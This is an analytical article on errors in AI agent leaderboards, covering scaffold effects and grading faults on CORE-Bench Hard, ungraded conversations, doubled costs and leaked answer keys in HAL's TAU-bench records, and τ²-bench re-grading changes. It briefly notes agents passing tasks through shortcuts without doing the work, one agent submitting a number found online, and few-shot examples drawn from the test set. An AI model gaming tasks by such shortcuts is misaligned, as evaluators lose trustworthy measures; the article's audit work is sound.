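| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, after manual review | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The change of scaffold added 35.6 points and the manual review 17.7. The maintainers named four kinds of error:

- The prediction interval penalised tiny floating-point differences, which arise because computers store decimals with limited precision.
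- Some questions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected a valid reading.
- The agent sometimes used a correct method that the maintainers had not expected.
- One task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

The errors affected nine tasks. The maintainers accepted the agent's work on eight and removed the one with the dead link. They counted two real failures, in which the agent could not set up the software a paper needed or picked the wrong results.

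These figures do not quite add up. If 35 tasks had passed and the review added eight, the total would be 43, not 42. The agent may have already passed one of the eight, in which case the review changed only seven verdicts. Removing the unsolvable task would then account for about two of the 17.7 points, and the new verdicts for the other 16. Alternatively, the removed task may have been among the 35 passes. That would be odd, since its data had disappeared, but an agent can sometimes find an answer in files supplied with a paper. Either way, the grader had rejected between a sixth and a fifth of the agent's correct work.

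As with SWE-bench, the errors went unnoticed until agents were strong enough to expose them. The best agent scored about 20% when the maintainers built the benchmark.

Nadgir and colleagues later searched the logs of stronger agents for problems in all 45 tasks:

| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the key has the lowest |
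| Faulty or unclear question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one |
| Grading too strict | 7 | The key has a rounded figure, and the agent reports the unrounded one |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data is no longer online |
| Answer available without the work | 20 | Counting rows in a data file gives the answer without running the paper's analysis |

Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one problem.

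### Correcting only the leader's failures

The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both the automatic score and the corrected 95.5% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The other 48 rows have only automatic scores. Reviewing only the best agent is a reasonable way to support the claim that agents can now do nearly all the tasks, but it makes the comparison between agents unequal, because automatic scoring may also have rejected correct work from any of the others.

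Correcting the other agents' scores could greatly reduce Opus 4.5's lead. The next agent on the list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, passed 28 of 45 tasks. If the grader had wrongly failed it on all eight re-graded tasks, its corrected score would be 36 out of 44, or 82%. Opus 4.5 would still lead, but by 14 points instead of the 33 between its 95.5% and Sonnet 4.5's uncorrected 62.2%.

The headline comparison of 42% with 95% has the same problem, because the maintainers did not publish a corrected score for the CORE-Agent run either. If the errors were limited to the same tasks, the corrected score would be between 43% and 61%. With corrected grading on both sides, the scaffold effect could therefore be from 34 to 52 points, so the measured 36 is near the low end.

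The review also checked only the failures for correct work, although some of the agent's passes may have come from the 20 tasks with shortcuts. The maintainers verified Carlini's findings themselves, but his employer makes both the model and the scaffold, which is another reason to check every row the same way. HAL offers its run records for download, so someone could re-grade them all.

The maintainers eventually revised the benchmark. For version 1.1, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39. They changed the grader to allow a small tolerance at both ends of the interval and to accept unrounded numbers. For some questions it now accepts more than one answer, such as any of the three p-values that one paper's code produces. They then ran 20 agents on the new version. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code passed 35 of the 39 tasks (89.7%), and the best agent passed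 all of them. These results still supported the claim that agents had essentially solved the benchmark, although Opus 4.5 scored below its earlier 95%.

Other versions of the benchmark have different rules. Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a separate implementation, removes trailing punctuation before it compares answers, and since 23 December 2025 it has rounded the agent's number to the precision of the reference answer. Under these rules, the answer in the 0.9121 example above would pass, but the original grader would still reject it.

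### The same two scaffolds with other models

HAL tested four Claude models in both scaffolds. These are the automatic scores from its *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages, with the better of two reasoning settings for CORE-Agent:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
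| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Opus 4.1 ranks first with CORE-Agent, nine points ahead of its successor, Opus 4.5, but last with Claude Code, 36 points behind Opus 4.5. The reversal is mostly due to Opus 4.5 scoring much higher with Claude Code. Opus 4.1 does better with CORE-Agent by only four tasks in a single run, and this advantage disappears at the higher reasoning setting, where it scores 42.2% with CORE-Agent, the same as with Claude Code.

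Siegel and colleagues made CORE-Agent in 2024 by adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, to CORE-Bench. After studying how AutoGPT failed, they added a check on the format of the answer file and hints such as which program to use for reading PDFs. With the model GPT-4o, these changes raised the Hard score from 6.7% to 21.5%. HAL's later version uses a software library that makes it easy to switch models, but *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the agent's prompts still direct the model specifically towards CORE-Bench's tasks.

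HAL also runs a generalist scaffold that uses the same prompts and tools across several benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent and 11.1% with the generalist scaffold, while o4-mini at high effort scored 26.7% and 35.6%. Even when every model uses the same scaffold, the choice of scaffold favours some models over others.

The maintainers offered two possible explanations for the jump in Opus 4.5's score. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones. The results on version 1.1 do not fit either explanation very well:

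| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

Opus 4.6 solved everything in CORE-Agent, where it should have done badly if detailed instructions held back strong models. It also did not need Claude Code to reach the top score. GPT-5.4 did much better in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in CORE-Agent, but it also did fairly well in OpenCode, which OpenAI did not make.

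The gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code for Opus 4.5 has also shrunk from 16 tasks to three. The new tasks cannot fully explain this, because even if Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent solved all ten and repeated its 19 earlier passes, it must also have passed at least three old tasks it had failed before. Corrected grading, edited questions and luck could each have contributed.

The logs show that the scaffold changed how GPT-5.4 got its answers. It used an image-reading tool to get its answer from a figure in 56% of its runs with CORE-Agent and 1% with Codex CLI. Reading the figure usually works after the paper's code has run properly, but agents that resort to it after giving up on the code are right only about half the time.

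In one CORE-Agent task, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder, so the agent's input folder was empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 encountered the same broken links, repaired them and passed. Repairing a broken setup is a useful skill, but GPT-5.4 did not face this fault in Codex CLI. The comparison therefore partly measures how well each scaffold fitted the test environment.

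The time limits were unequal too. Nadgir and colleagues allowed CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. On the task with the misplaced data, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code calculated the right answer but ran out of time before the evaluation software collected it. A longer limit would have reduced CORE-Agent's lead for that model from three tasks to two.

### Liu and Han's reruns

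Liu and Han's seven-model experiment is the best evidence against a general scaffold effect of this size. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison. Repeating a run in the same scaffold also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

Agents also edited nearly the same files in two runs with the same model, whether or not the scaffold changed. Liu and Han checked two Qwen models for tasks that one scaffold could reliably solve and another could not. In 12 cases, only one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each of the two rounds of runs. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

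Claude models also did no better in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, than in other scaffolds. Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. With the older Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code scored within one task of the current release.

CORE-Bench Hard also has 45 tasks, so Liu and Han's figures offer a rough comparison. Opus 4.5 passed 16 more tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, so the outcome changed on at least 36% of tasks. That is nearly three times the rate at which outcomes changed between reruns on SWE-bench, and the effect is almost certainly real. The four-task drop for Opus 4.1 is well within what a rerun might produce.

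Both sets of results can be right because they involve different kinds of scaffolds. Liu and Han compared three finished products that many programmers use, whereas CORE-Agent is a research tool whose makers adapted it to the weaknesses of a 2024 model. On version 1.1, the gaps between the developers' own scaffolds and OpenCode were 8 to 13 points, or three to five tasks, in single runs. The extreme results all involve CORE-Agent. The tasks also differ, since reproducing a paper involves reading figures and installing old software, and a scaffold can help or hinder both.

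Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did find some large effects. He tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, with three attempts per question and predictions registered in advance. The choice of scaffold changed the score of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by up to 28 points on the harder questions. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but on those questions the strongest Claude model gained the most from a structured one. His scaffolds organise the work in different ways, for example by splitting planning and execution between parts of the system, so they probably differ more from one another than Liu and Han's three coding products do.

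Training may also matter. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's trajectories lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. Their own results suggest that leading commercial models are not usually this specialised, at least for repairing code.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

HAL's makers had assumed that any model would work about equally well in any reasonable scaffold. If so, they could compare models fairly using one common scaffold, and no developer could gain by putting more effort into prompts and tools. The Opus 4.5 result made them doubt this. Testing with a common scaffold measures how well a model works in that scaffold, which may be very different from how well it works for a customer.

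The alternative is to give each model the scaffold that suits it best. This is closer to how people use the models, but the search for the best scaffold is rarely equally thorough for every model. Reporting the highest score from several scaffolds also lets luck raise the result. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that choosing the best of the three scaffolds for each task would give Opus 4.5 a perfect score. Three runs in the same scaffold would also solve more tasks between them than one run does, so part of that perfect score may be due to chance.

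HAL's list in December 2025 mixed the two approaches. It included Claude Code results for four Claude models but no Codex CLI results for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent, 51 points behind Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. On version 1.1, with each model in its developer's scaffold, GPT-5 scored 84.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 89.7%, a difference of two tasks. The new tasks and grader account for some of the change, but the scaffolds probably caused most of the 51-point gap.

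Public leaderboards usually contain too little data to correct for this. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) collected 168 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, while 39 of the 65 scaffolds had run only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, no statistical method can separate their effects on the score.

The two approaches measure different things, and a leaderboard can publish both in separate columns. The common-scaffold column would need more than one scaffold, since the same four Claude models rank so differently under CORE-Agent and Claude Code. For the best-scaffold column, every developer would need the same allowance of time and tuning. HAL's makers said they would look for scaffolds that suit particular models and ask outsiders for suggestions. They also called on AI companies to disclose the scaffolds behind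 their published results.

Disclosure would have to include the version number. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where the model stopped much sooner and wrote a quarter as much.

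## HAL and τ²-bench: graders that did not run and scores that changed

On HAL's leaderboard for the airline tasks in TAU-bench, a general-purpose scaffold scored well below one written for the benchmark. The gap was 13 points on the 41 tasks that involve the database. But the grader had run on only about half of the general-purpose scaffold's conversations, and HAL's evaluation harness had recorded the rest as failures. The gap disappears when every conversation is graded.

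Researchers at Princeton and several other universities built HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, partly to prevent such errors. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for at least four of its nine models in the same scaffold. HAL's harness runs any agent on any of the nine benchmarks, records every model call and reports cost alongside accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 rollouts, each one agent's attempt at one task, which cost about $40,000 in total. HAL's home page listed 26,597 rollouts in November 2026.

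The team also publishes the complete logs, encrypted to keep automated scrapers from adding the tasks to training data. Anyone can download the decryption script. The team used the logs to discover that a third airline scaffold had been exposed to test tasks, and withdrew that scaffold's results.

The same logs let an outsider check HAL. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated parts of HAL and of the τ²-bench leaderboard entirely from public files, without running an agent or calling a model. Liu, of Shandong University, also co-wrote the scaffold comparison by Liu and Han. The audit found four kinds of error, each of which had produced a believable number.

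### Conversations that never reached the grader

TAU-bench checks the database and the agent's messages only when a conversation formally ends. A conversation formally ends when the agent calls a tool that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies to the agent with a stop marker. Tool-Calling, the scaffold written for TAU-bench, reached one of these endings in nearly every conversation.

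HAL's own scaffold, the Generalist, runs its loop to the end, sends the simulated customer one last message and exits. If it has already transferred the customer, the grader has run. Otherwise, the customer usually doesn't reply with the stop marker, so the grader doesn't run and the harness stores a score of zero without checking the database.

Liu found that the grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded conversations ended after a median of nine actions, far below the step limit, so the agents had not simply run out of steps.

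The final database depends only on the tool calls, so Liu could use the raw logs to grade the conversations that had no verdict. Liu repeated the agent's calls in the version of TAU-bench that HAL had used, then applied the benchmark's own rule. To check this method, Liu also replayed conversations that already had a verdict. The replay matched the stored verdict 97% of the time for Tool-Calling and 84% of the time for the Generalist. Almost all the Generalist disagreements were stored passes that the replay marked as failures, so the Generalist's corrected scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

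Across all the models HAL ran in the Generalist scaffold, accuracy on the 41 tasks rises from 30% to 43%. Scores in the Tool-Calling scaffold change by at most 2.5 points. For the nine models HAL ran in both, the two scaffolds go from 13 points apart to tied.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
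| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The share of correct attempts recorded as failures (f in the first section's formula) was about 30% for the Generalist scaffold and close to zero for Tool-Calling. The difference comes from how each scaffold ends the conversation, not from how well it serves customers.

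The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but five of the seven gaps are now three points or less. No single comparison is firm, because each of the Generalist's scores is based on only 40 to 82 conversations. The largest remaining gap, for o3, is 11 points, and its standard error is also about 11 points because each side has only about 40 conversations. Liu relies only on the direction of the change, which favours the Generalist for every model.

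The correction also changes the order of models within the Generalist. In the published scores, o4-mini was two points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model on most of HAL's benchmarks. After full grading, o4-mini is six points ahead. The two scaffolds have 27 runs in total, each a single pass through the tasks, and full grading reverses the order of 48 of the 351 possible pairs of runs, or 14%.

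### What the extra passes consist of

Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass such tasks by doing nothing. The per-model figures imply 75 to 80 new passes in 613 conversations, and only 23 of them are on tasks that require a change to the database.

On the tasks that do require a change, the Generalist's score rises from 28% to 33%. An agent that does nothing fails these tasks, and in all 23 newly passed conversations the agent had made the required change. These were false failures, scored zero even though the customer's booking was correct.

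Liu argues that the lenient rule doesn't spoil the comparison because it applied equally to Tool-Calling. That is right about the leaderboard, since the same grader now scores both scaffolds, but the argument gives weaker support for the claim that they are equally good at the job. A scaffold that too often leaves the database unchanged loses no points on tasks that need no change. Liu does not report Tool-Calling's score on the other tasks separately, so the two scaffolds might not tie on those.

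The two scaffolds also had different step limits, and Tool-Calling put the airline's policy in the system prompt, while the Generalist had to open a file to read it. Liu took the benchmark's answer key as given, including the errors that HAL's makers have since listed.

HAL's broader conclusion about general-purpose scaffolds mostly holds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that they "sacrifice substantial accuracy", and its figures come from two other benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset. Some of those gaps are large enough to need checking. On the SWE-bench subset, o3 solved 46% of the tasks in the specialised scaffold and none in the Generalist. That may be a real weakness, but a broken connection would also produce a zero, and Liu's audit did not re-grade that benchmark.

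The affected conversations also contributed to HAL's finding that giving a model more room to reason did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Three of the 36 used the Generalist on the airline tasks. In one of these three, which is among the most striking of the 36, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% at its standard setting and 32% with high reasoning, according to HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page. Part of that drop may have come from conversations that never reached the grader, but Liu's figures pool the two settings, so they don't show how much. The general finding holds without the three airline comparisons, because at least 18 of the other 33 would still show no improvement.

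### Reporting the graded fraction

Liu proposes printing, next to every score, the share of conversations that reached the grader, so that readers can work out how far the score might be off. If a scaffold scores 30% and 51% of its conversations were graded, the full score must lie between 30%, if every ungraded conversation was a failure, and 79%, if every one was a success. For a scaffold with 98% graded, the range is only two points wide. The 13-point gap between the scaffolds would have been much smaller than the width of the Generalist's range.

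The harness already has this number, so reporting it takes almost no extra work. A high graded fraction rules out one kind of false failure but not others. HAL's makers describe agents that hit a model provider's request limit and gave up without reporting an error, after which the harness recorded a wrong answer. If the grader runs on the empty answer, such an attempt still counts as graded.

### A cost column that counted some calls twice

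HAL reports the cost of each run because a slightly more accurate agent may cost many times more. For many rows, the reported cost is twice the real one.

When an agent calls a model, the request usually passes through a general library that works with any provider, and then through the provider's own client. Weave, the logging tool that HAL uses, may record both steps as nested entries with the same reply and the same count of tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. HAL added up every entry in the log, so it counted such calls twice. Whether a call produced one entry or two depended on the scaffold and the provider.

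Liu examined 134 runs with logs and found that 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct count. Liu could match 94 leaderboard rows to a log, and 44 of them showed a doubled cost. One of these, Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning in the Tool-Calling scaffold, is listed at $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99.

HAL doubled some costs but not others, which can reverse comparisons between agents. Doubling every cost would have left them unaffected. Suppose agent A scores 50% for $60 and agent B scores 48% for $80. A is more accurate and cheaper, so B is the worse choice. If the harness doubles only A's cost, A appears to cost $120, and B looks like a sensible choice for someone on a budget. HAL's charts draw a line through the agents that offer the best accuracy at each price, and B would wrongly appear on that line.

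The leaderboard lists a cost of $69.78 for the same Opus 4.1 model in Tool-Calling at its standard setting, so a reader would conclude that high reasoning more than doubled the cost. That is right if HAL doubled the $69.78 figure too, but if $69.78 is correct, high reasoning added about 7%. A reader can't tell from the two rows which is the case.

The doubling error matters less where agents' costs differ by much more than a factor of two. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that one agent cost $1,577 on Online Mind2Web, while another with similar accuracy cost $171, a ninefold difference. Even if only the higher figure had been doubled by mistake, that agent would still have cost 4.6 times as much as the other. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs in the simplest scaffold have correct costs, while most runs in the other two are listed at about twice the true figure.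 Comparisons between scaffolds therefore make the simplest one look cheaper relative to the others than it is.

HAL's team had noticed the duplicate entries and removed redundant calls that came from Weave when it prepared the logs for its study of agent behaviour. The cost calculation used separate code that did not remove them. HAL's costs also leave out the discount that providers give for text they have recently processed, and the paper acknowledges this omission for the SWE-Agent scaffold.

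Liu suggests counting only the outermost entry for each call and publishing the ratio between the two totals. A ratio of exactly two would be an obvious sign of double counting.

### The answer key inside the agent's record

TAU-bench's grader resets the database and runs the reference solution to determine what the database should look like. It runs the solution with the same function that carries out the agent's actions, and that function adds every action to a list. HAL saved this list as a record of the agent's actions.

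As a result, 68% of the 2,334 public airline records contain actions that the grader took. In 58 of them, the agent used no tools, but the record shows every lookup and booking change in the reference solution. Anyone reading such a record would think the agent had handled the request correctly and wonder why it failed.

The extra actions did not change any score, but they affect later uses of the records, such as counting how many steps agents take or studying their mistakes. A model trained on the records would be trained partly on the answer key. To test how badly the records misrepresent the agents, Liu repeated the listed actions and graded the result. For records whose reference solution has at least two steps, the new grade matched the stored one 70% of the time, and 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

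Trimming the end of the record does not always remove the grader's actions. They usually come last, but when the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, the harness added the agent's closing message after the grader ran, which left the grader's actions in the middle. Liu also used these actions to tell which conversations the grader had run on, because a grader that never ran could not have left any. Liu's first report, in September 2026, looked for them only at the end and so classed 73 graded conversations as ungraded. The November figures correct this.

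Labeling each action as the agent's, the customer's or the grader's would have prevented the problem. Running the grader in a separate copy of the environment is even better.

### Old conversations under new graders

τ²-bench has a command for re-grading, so that old results can stay on the leaderboard when the grader changes. Liu re-graded public files with four versions of the software. By combining the grading code of one version with the task data of another, Liu could see which of the two had changed a score.

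The most orderly case was a set of fixes to the banking tasks in version 1.0.1. The maintainers warned that banking scores from before and after the fixes were not comparable, and published both sets. They expected scores to rise, except that one corrected answer might cause a failure. In Liu's re-grading, no pass became a failure. The fixes still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions. Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth, which could account for three of the four reversals.

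The banking fixes made the scores more accurate, and the maintainers announced them, so it seems wrong to count the fixes as an error. But someone who had quoted Gemini's ninth place would have been reporting a rank distorted by the old grader's faults, and someone who compared an old banking score with a new one would have credited a model with the effect of the fixes.

The airline tasks changed with less notice. In March 2026 Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released τ³-Bench, an expanded version that included users' fixes to the existing tasks. Its software, version 1.0.0, changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The changelog mentions the fixes but has no warning that old and new scores are not comparable.

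Liu regraded four older sets of airline results under the new criteria. The verdict changed for 77 of 800 conversations, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. The changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped ranks. A seven-point drop is as large as many of the improvements that developers announce for a new model.

In the telecom tasks, the error came from the re-grading command. The simulated customer normally has its own tools, including phone settings. In τ²-bench's solo mode, there is no customer, and the agent uses those tools as well as its own. The command identifies solo files by a single agent name. Four public files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command treated them as ordinary conversations and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools.

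Each time a saved conversation called one of those tools, the environment reported that the tool did not exist. Since version 1.0.1, the command has issued a warning for such mismatches and continued. It then graded a phone on which half of the repairs had not been made. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one from 99% to 17%, and the command printed the result and finished without an error. A similar file from the agent whose name the command recognises kept its original score, which confirms that the name check was the cause.

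Liu found this fault in files from the project's repository and does not report any leaderboard position that depended on it. It may have had no practical effect so far. But a developer who re-graded one of these files would have had only a stream of warnings and an implausibly low score as reasons to suspect the software rather than the agent.

A leaderboard can make such changes visible by naming the grader and task versions behind each score and listing every verdict that a re-grading changed. A re-grading command can also stop when too many replies differ from those in the saved conversation. A volunteer has proposed adding this check to τ²-bench as an option.

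Some projects now use version numbers to show when scores are no longer comparable. Terminal-Bench raises the first number when a change to the tasks or the agent's environment requires developers to rerun their agents. It moved to 4.0 after removing tasks that every leading model could solve and changing the machine resources available to agents. Results for τ²-bench 2.0.0 are on a separate tab from those for 1.x, with a warning not to compare them.

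Inspect Evals has its own version of the τ²-bench banking tasks, which gives agents different ways to search the bank's documents. Inspect Evals warns that results from this version are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard.

### The maintainers' response

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own archive. By then the leaderboard carried notices dated 5 October. One says that costs are too high by an amount that varies between rows. Another calls the Generalist's airline scores a lower bound and warns against comparing them directly with Tool-Calling's. A third says to remove the reference actions before using the records, some of which have them in the middle.

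That quick and complete admission confirms that the HAL errors are real. The τ²-bench findings have less confirmation. By 3 November the maintainers had not replied to Liu's report, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was awaiting approval. The original TAU-bench project had not replied either, so its grader still adds its own actions to the agent's list.

HAL's numbers have not changed. The team archived the code in July 2026 and has stopped adding new models while it studies agent reliability. As of 3 November it had not recalculated the costs, and the downloadable records still contained the grader's actions. A notice on a web page doesn't reach people who downloaded the records earlier or copied a score into a paper. Liu proposes putting a list of known errors inside the archive, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the list.

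Liu expects to find similar faults elsewhere, because every benchmark with a conversation needs a rule for when the conversation is over, and every new scaffold may end it differently. This is reasonable, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common the faults are. Outsiders could find these errors only because both leaderboards publish their agents' conversations, not just scores.

A copy of HAL's home page from 16 November still showed the old airline scores. The Generalist scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tied for first place with the Tool-Calling scaffold with o4-mini, at 56% over all 50 tasks. Liu's re-grading added about three passes per run for the Claude model, so the Generalist probably should have ranked first alone, even though the published comparison had made it look like the weaker scaffold.

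## TAU-bench Airline: agents given worked examples against agents given none

The third airline scaffold put worked examples into the model's prompt. HAL withdrew its results because of exposure to test tasks, but the logs are still public, and Liu re-graded them with the others. GPT-4.1 scores 29% with Tool-Calling and 51% with this few-shot agent, while DeepSeek V3 drops from 38% to 22%.

### What a worked example gives an agent

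A worked example for an airline agent is a record of a finished conversation, including the customer's request, the agent's lookups and replies, and any change to the booking. It shows the model how to write a tool call and in what order to use the tools, such as checking the fare before promising a change. It can also show how strictly to apply a rule that the model might otherwise bend. For instance, the agent in the example may refuse to change a non-refundable ticket even when the customer pleads.

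Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested the effect of worked examples using AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. GPT-4o solved 35.1% of 168 test tasks with no example and 50.6% with one handwritten example. The average number of steps it took also fell from 21.9 to 14.6, probably because it needed less trial and error to learn how the apps work.

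The same model's score therefore changes by 15 points depending on a few pages of text in its prompt. If a table lists GPT-4o's 50.6% next to another model's zero-shot score, readers will credit GPT-4o itself with the gain from the example.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

A well-known case of unequal prompting involves language models rather than agents. In December 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five worked examples. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question, and Google took the majority answer if enough attempts agreed.

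Google's own technical report includes the like-for-like figures:

| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% |

On MMLU, Gemini Ultra leads GPT-4 by 2.7 points with 32 attempts, but GPT-4 leads by 2.7 under the other method. Switching to 32 attempts raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9, so one model's gain could not be used to predict the other's. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, far too many for chance to explain the difference.

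### The agent HAL withdrew

The few-shot airline agent came from TAU-bench's official code and loads its examples from a file in the benchmark's repository. HAL ran it with a range of models for about $1,000, then searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find particular behaviour in transcripts. The search revealed that the example file contained tasks from the test set. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* excludes the agent's results, and HAL removed them from the leaderboard on 8 December 2025, according to a notice on its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

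Few-shot prompting is legitimate if the examples come from outside the test set. Gupta and colleagues took theirs from AppWorld's training and development sets. They had GPT-4o attempt those tasks, giving it earlier solutions as examples, and kept the attempts that passed AppWorld's checks, which yielded solutions to 141 of 147 tasks. AppWorld keeps all three variants of each scenario in the same set, so no test task is a reworded copy of an example. The agent can learn from the examples how to use the apps, but it still has to solve the test task.

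An example taken from the test can reveal the solution. It may show the same customer with the same booking, and whether the right outcome is a refund, a new flight or a refusal. The agent then only has to recognise the customer and repeat that outcome.

HAL was right to withdraw the scores. Its paper calls them meaningless and warns that HAL might otherwise have published "artificially inflated performance numbers". The paper does not say how many test tasks were in the file, or how often an agent saw the solution to the task it was working on. Part of the data might be saved by comparing the file with the task list and counting only tasks that are not in the file. HAL holds that even partial overlap invalidates the results. That is true of the overall score, but a task that never appeared among the examples is still a fair test.

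### Five models gain and four lose

Liu's appendix gives nine models' scores in both agents on the 41 tasks that involve the database. Ungraded conversations do not distort this comparison, because re-grading has little or no effect on either agent's scores.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Few-shot, with leaked examples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 55% | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 46% | −3 |
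| o3 | 49% | 46% | −3 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 50% | +6 |
| o4-mini | 41% | 49% | +8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 22% | −16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 24% | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 51% | +22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 32% | +10 |

Claude Opus 4.1 ranks first both with and without examples, but with examples GPT-4.1 rises from eighth place to second and DeepSeek V3 falls from sixth to last. Comparing scores across the two columns would be misleading. GPT-4.1 with examples scores seven points more than GPT-5 without them, but GPT-5 leads by 15 points when both use Tool-Calling, and the two are one point apart when both have examples.

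Subtracting the average gain of 2.3 points from few-shot scores does not reliably give zero-shot scores. For GPT-4.1, it gives 49%, which is 20 points above the model's actual Tool-Calling score. For DeepSeek V3, it gives 20%, which is 18 points too low. Multiplying by a constant works no better, since with worked examples GPT-4.1's score rises by about three quarters and DeepSeek V3's falls by about two fifths.

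Some of this variation is luck, because each score comes from only one or two runs of about 41 tasks. If every score came from a single run and the two agents' runs were independent, chance alone would give the changes a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points. The standard deviation of the nine changes is 11, so the table does not prove that the models respond differently to examples. Both agents worked on the same tasks, which reduces the role of chance, so real differences are more likely than this rough calculation implies. A task-by-task analysis of the logs could give a firmer answer. Even if all the differences were luck, a converted score for any single model could easily be wrong by ten points, which is more than the gap between most neighbours in the table.

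The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the examples, because the agent that received them used a different scaffold. The few-shot agent may differ from Tool-Calling in other ways that help some models and hinder others. Four models scored lower with the few-shot agent, which is odd because leaked answers should raise scores if they have any effect.

Worked examples can also lower scores in simpler settings, which makes the drops more believable. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help* (2026) tested models on a classification task, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 on a combined accuracy measure without examples, 0.64 with two, and about 0.78 with five or eight. The study suggests that a few examples lead the model to reason about a question it would otherwise have answered directly and correctly. Nobody has tested whether something similar happened to DeepSeek V3 on the airline tasks.

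### What the Tool-Calling agent already has

Tool-Calling is zero-shot in the usual sense, because its prompt has no worked conversations. TAU-bench's project page describes it as the function-calling strategy from the original paper. The model gets descriptions of the tools and calls them in a set format. But it also gets a good deal of other help, including the airline's full policy in its system prompt. According to Anthropic, the standard TAU-bench environment includes a "think" tool, which lets the model write down its reasoning between actions.

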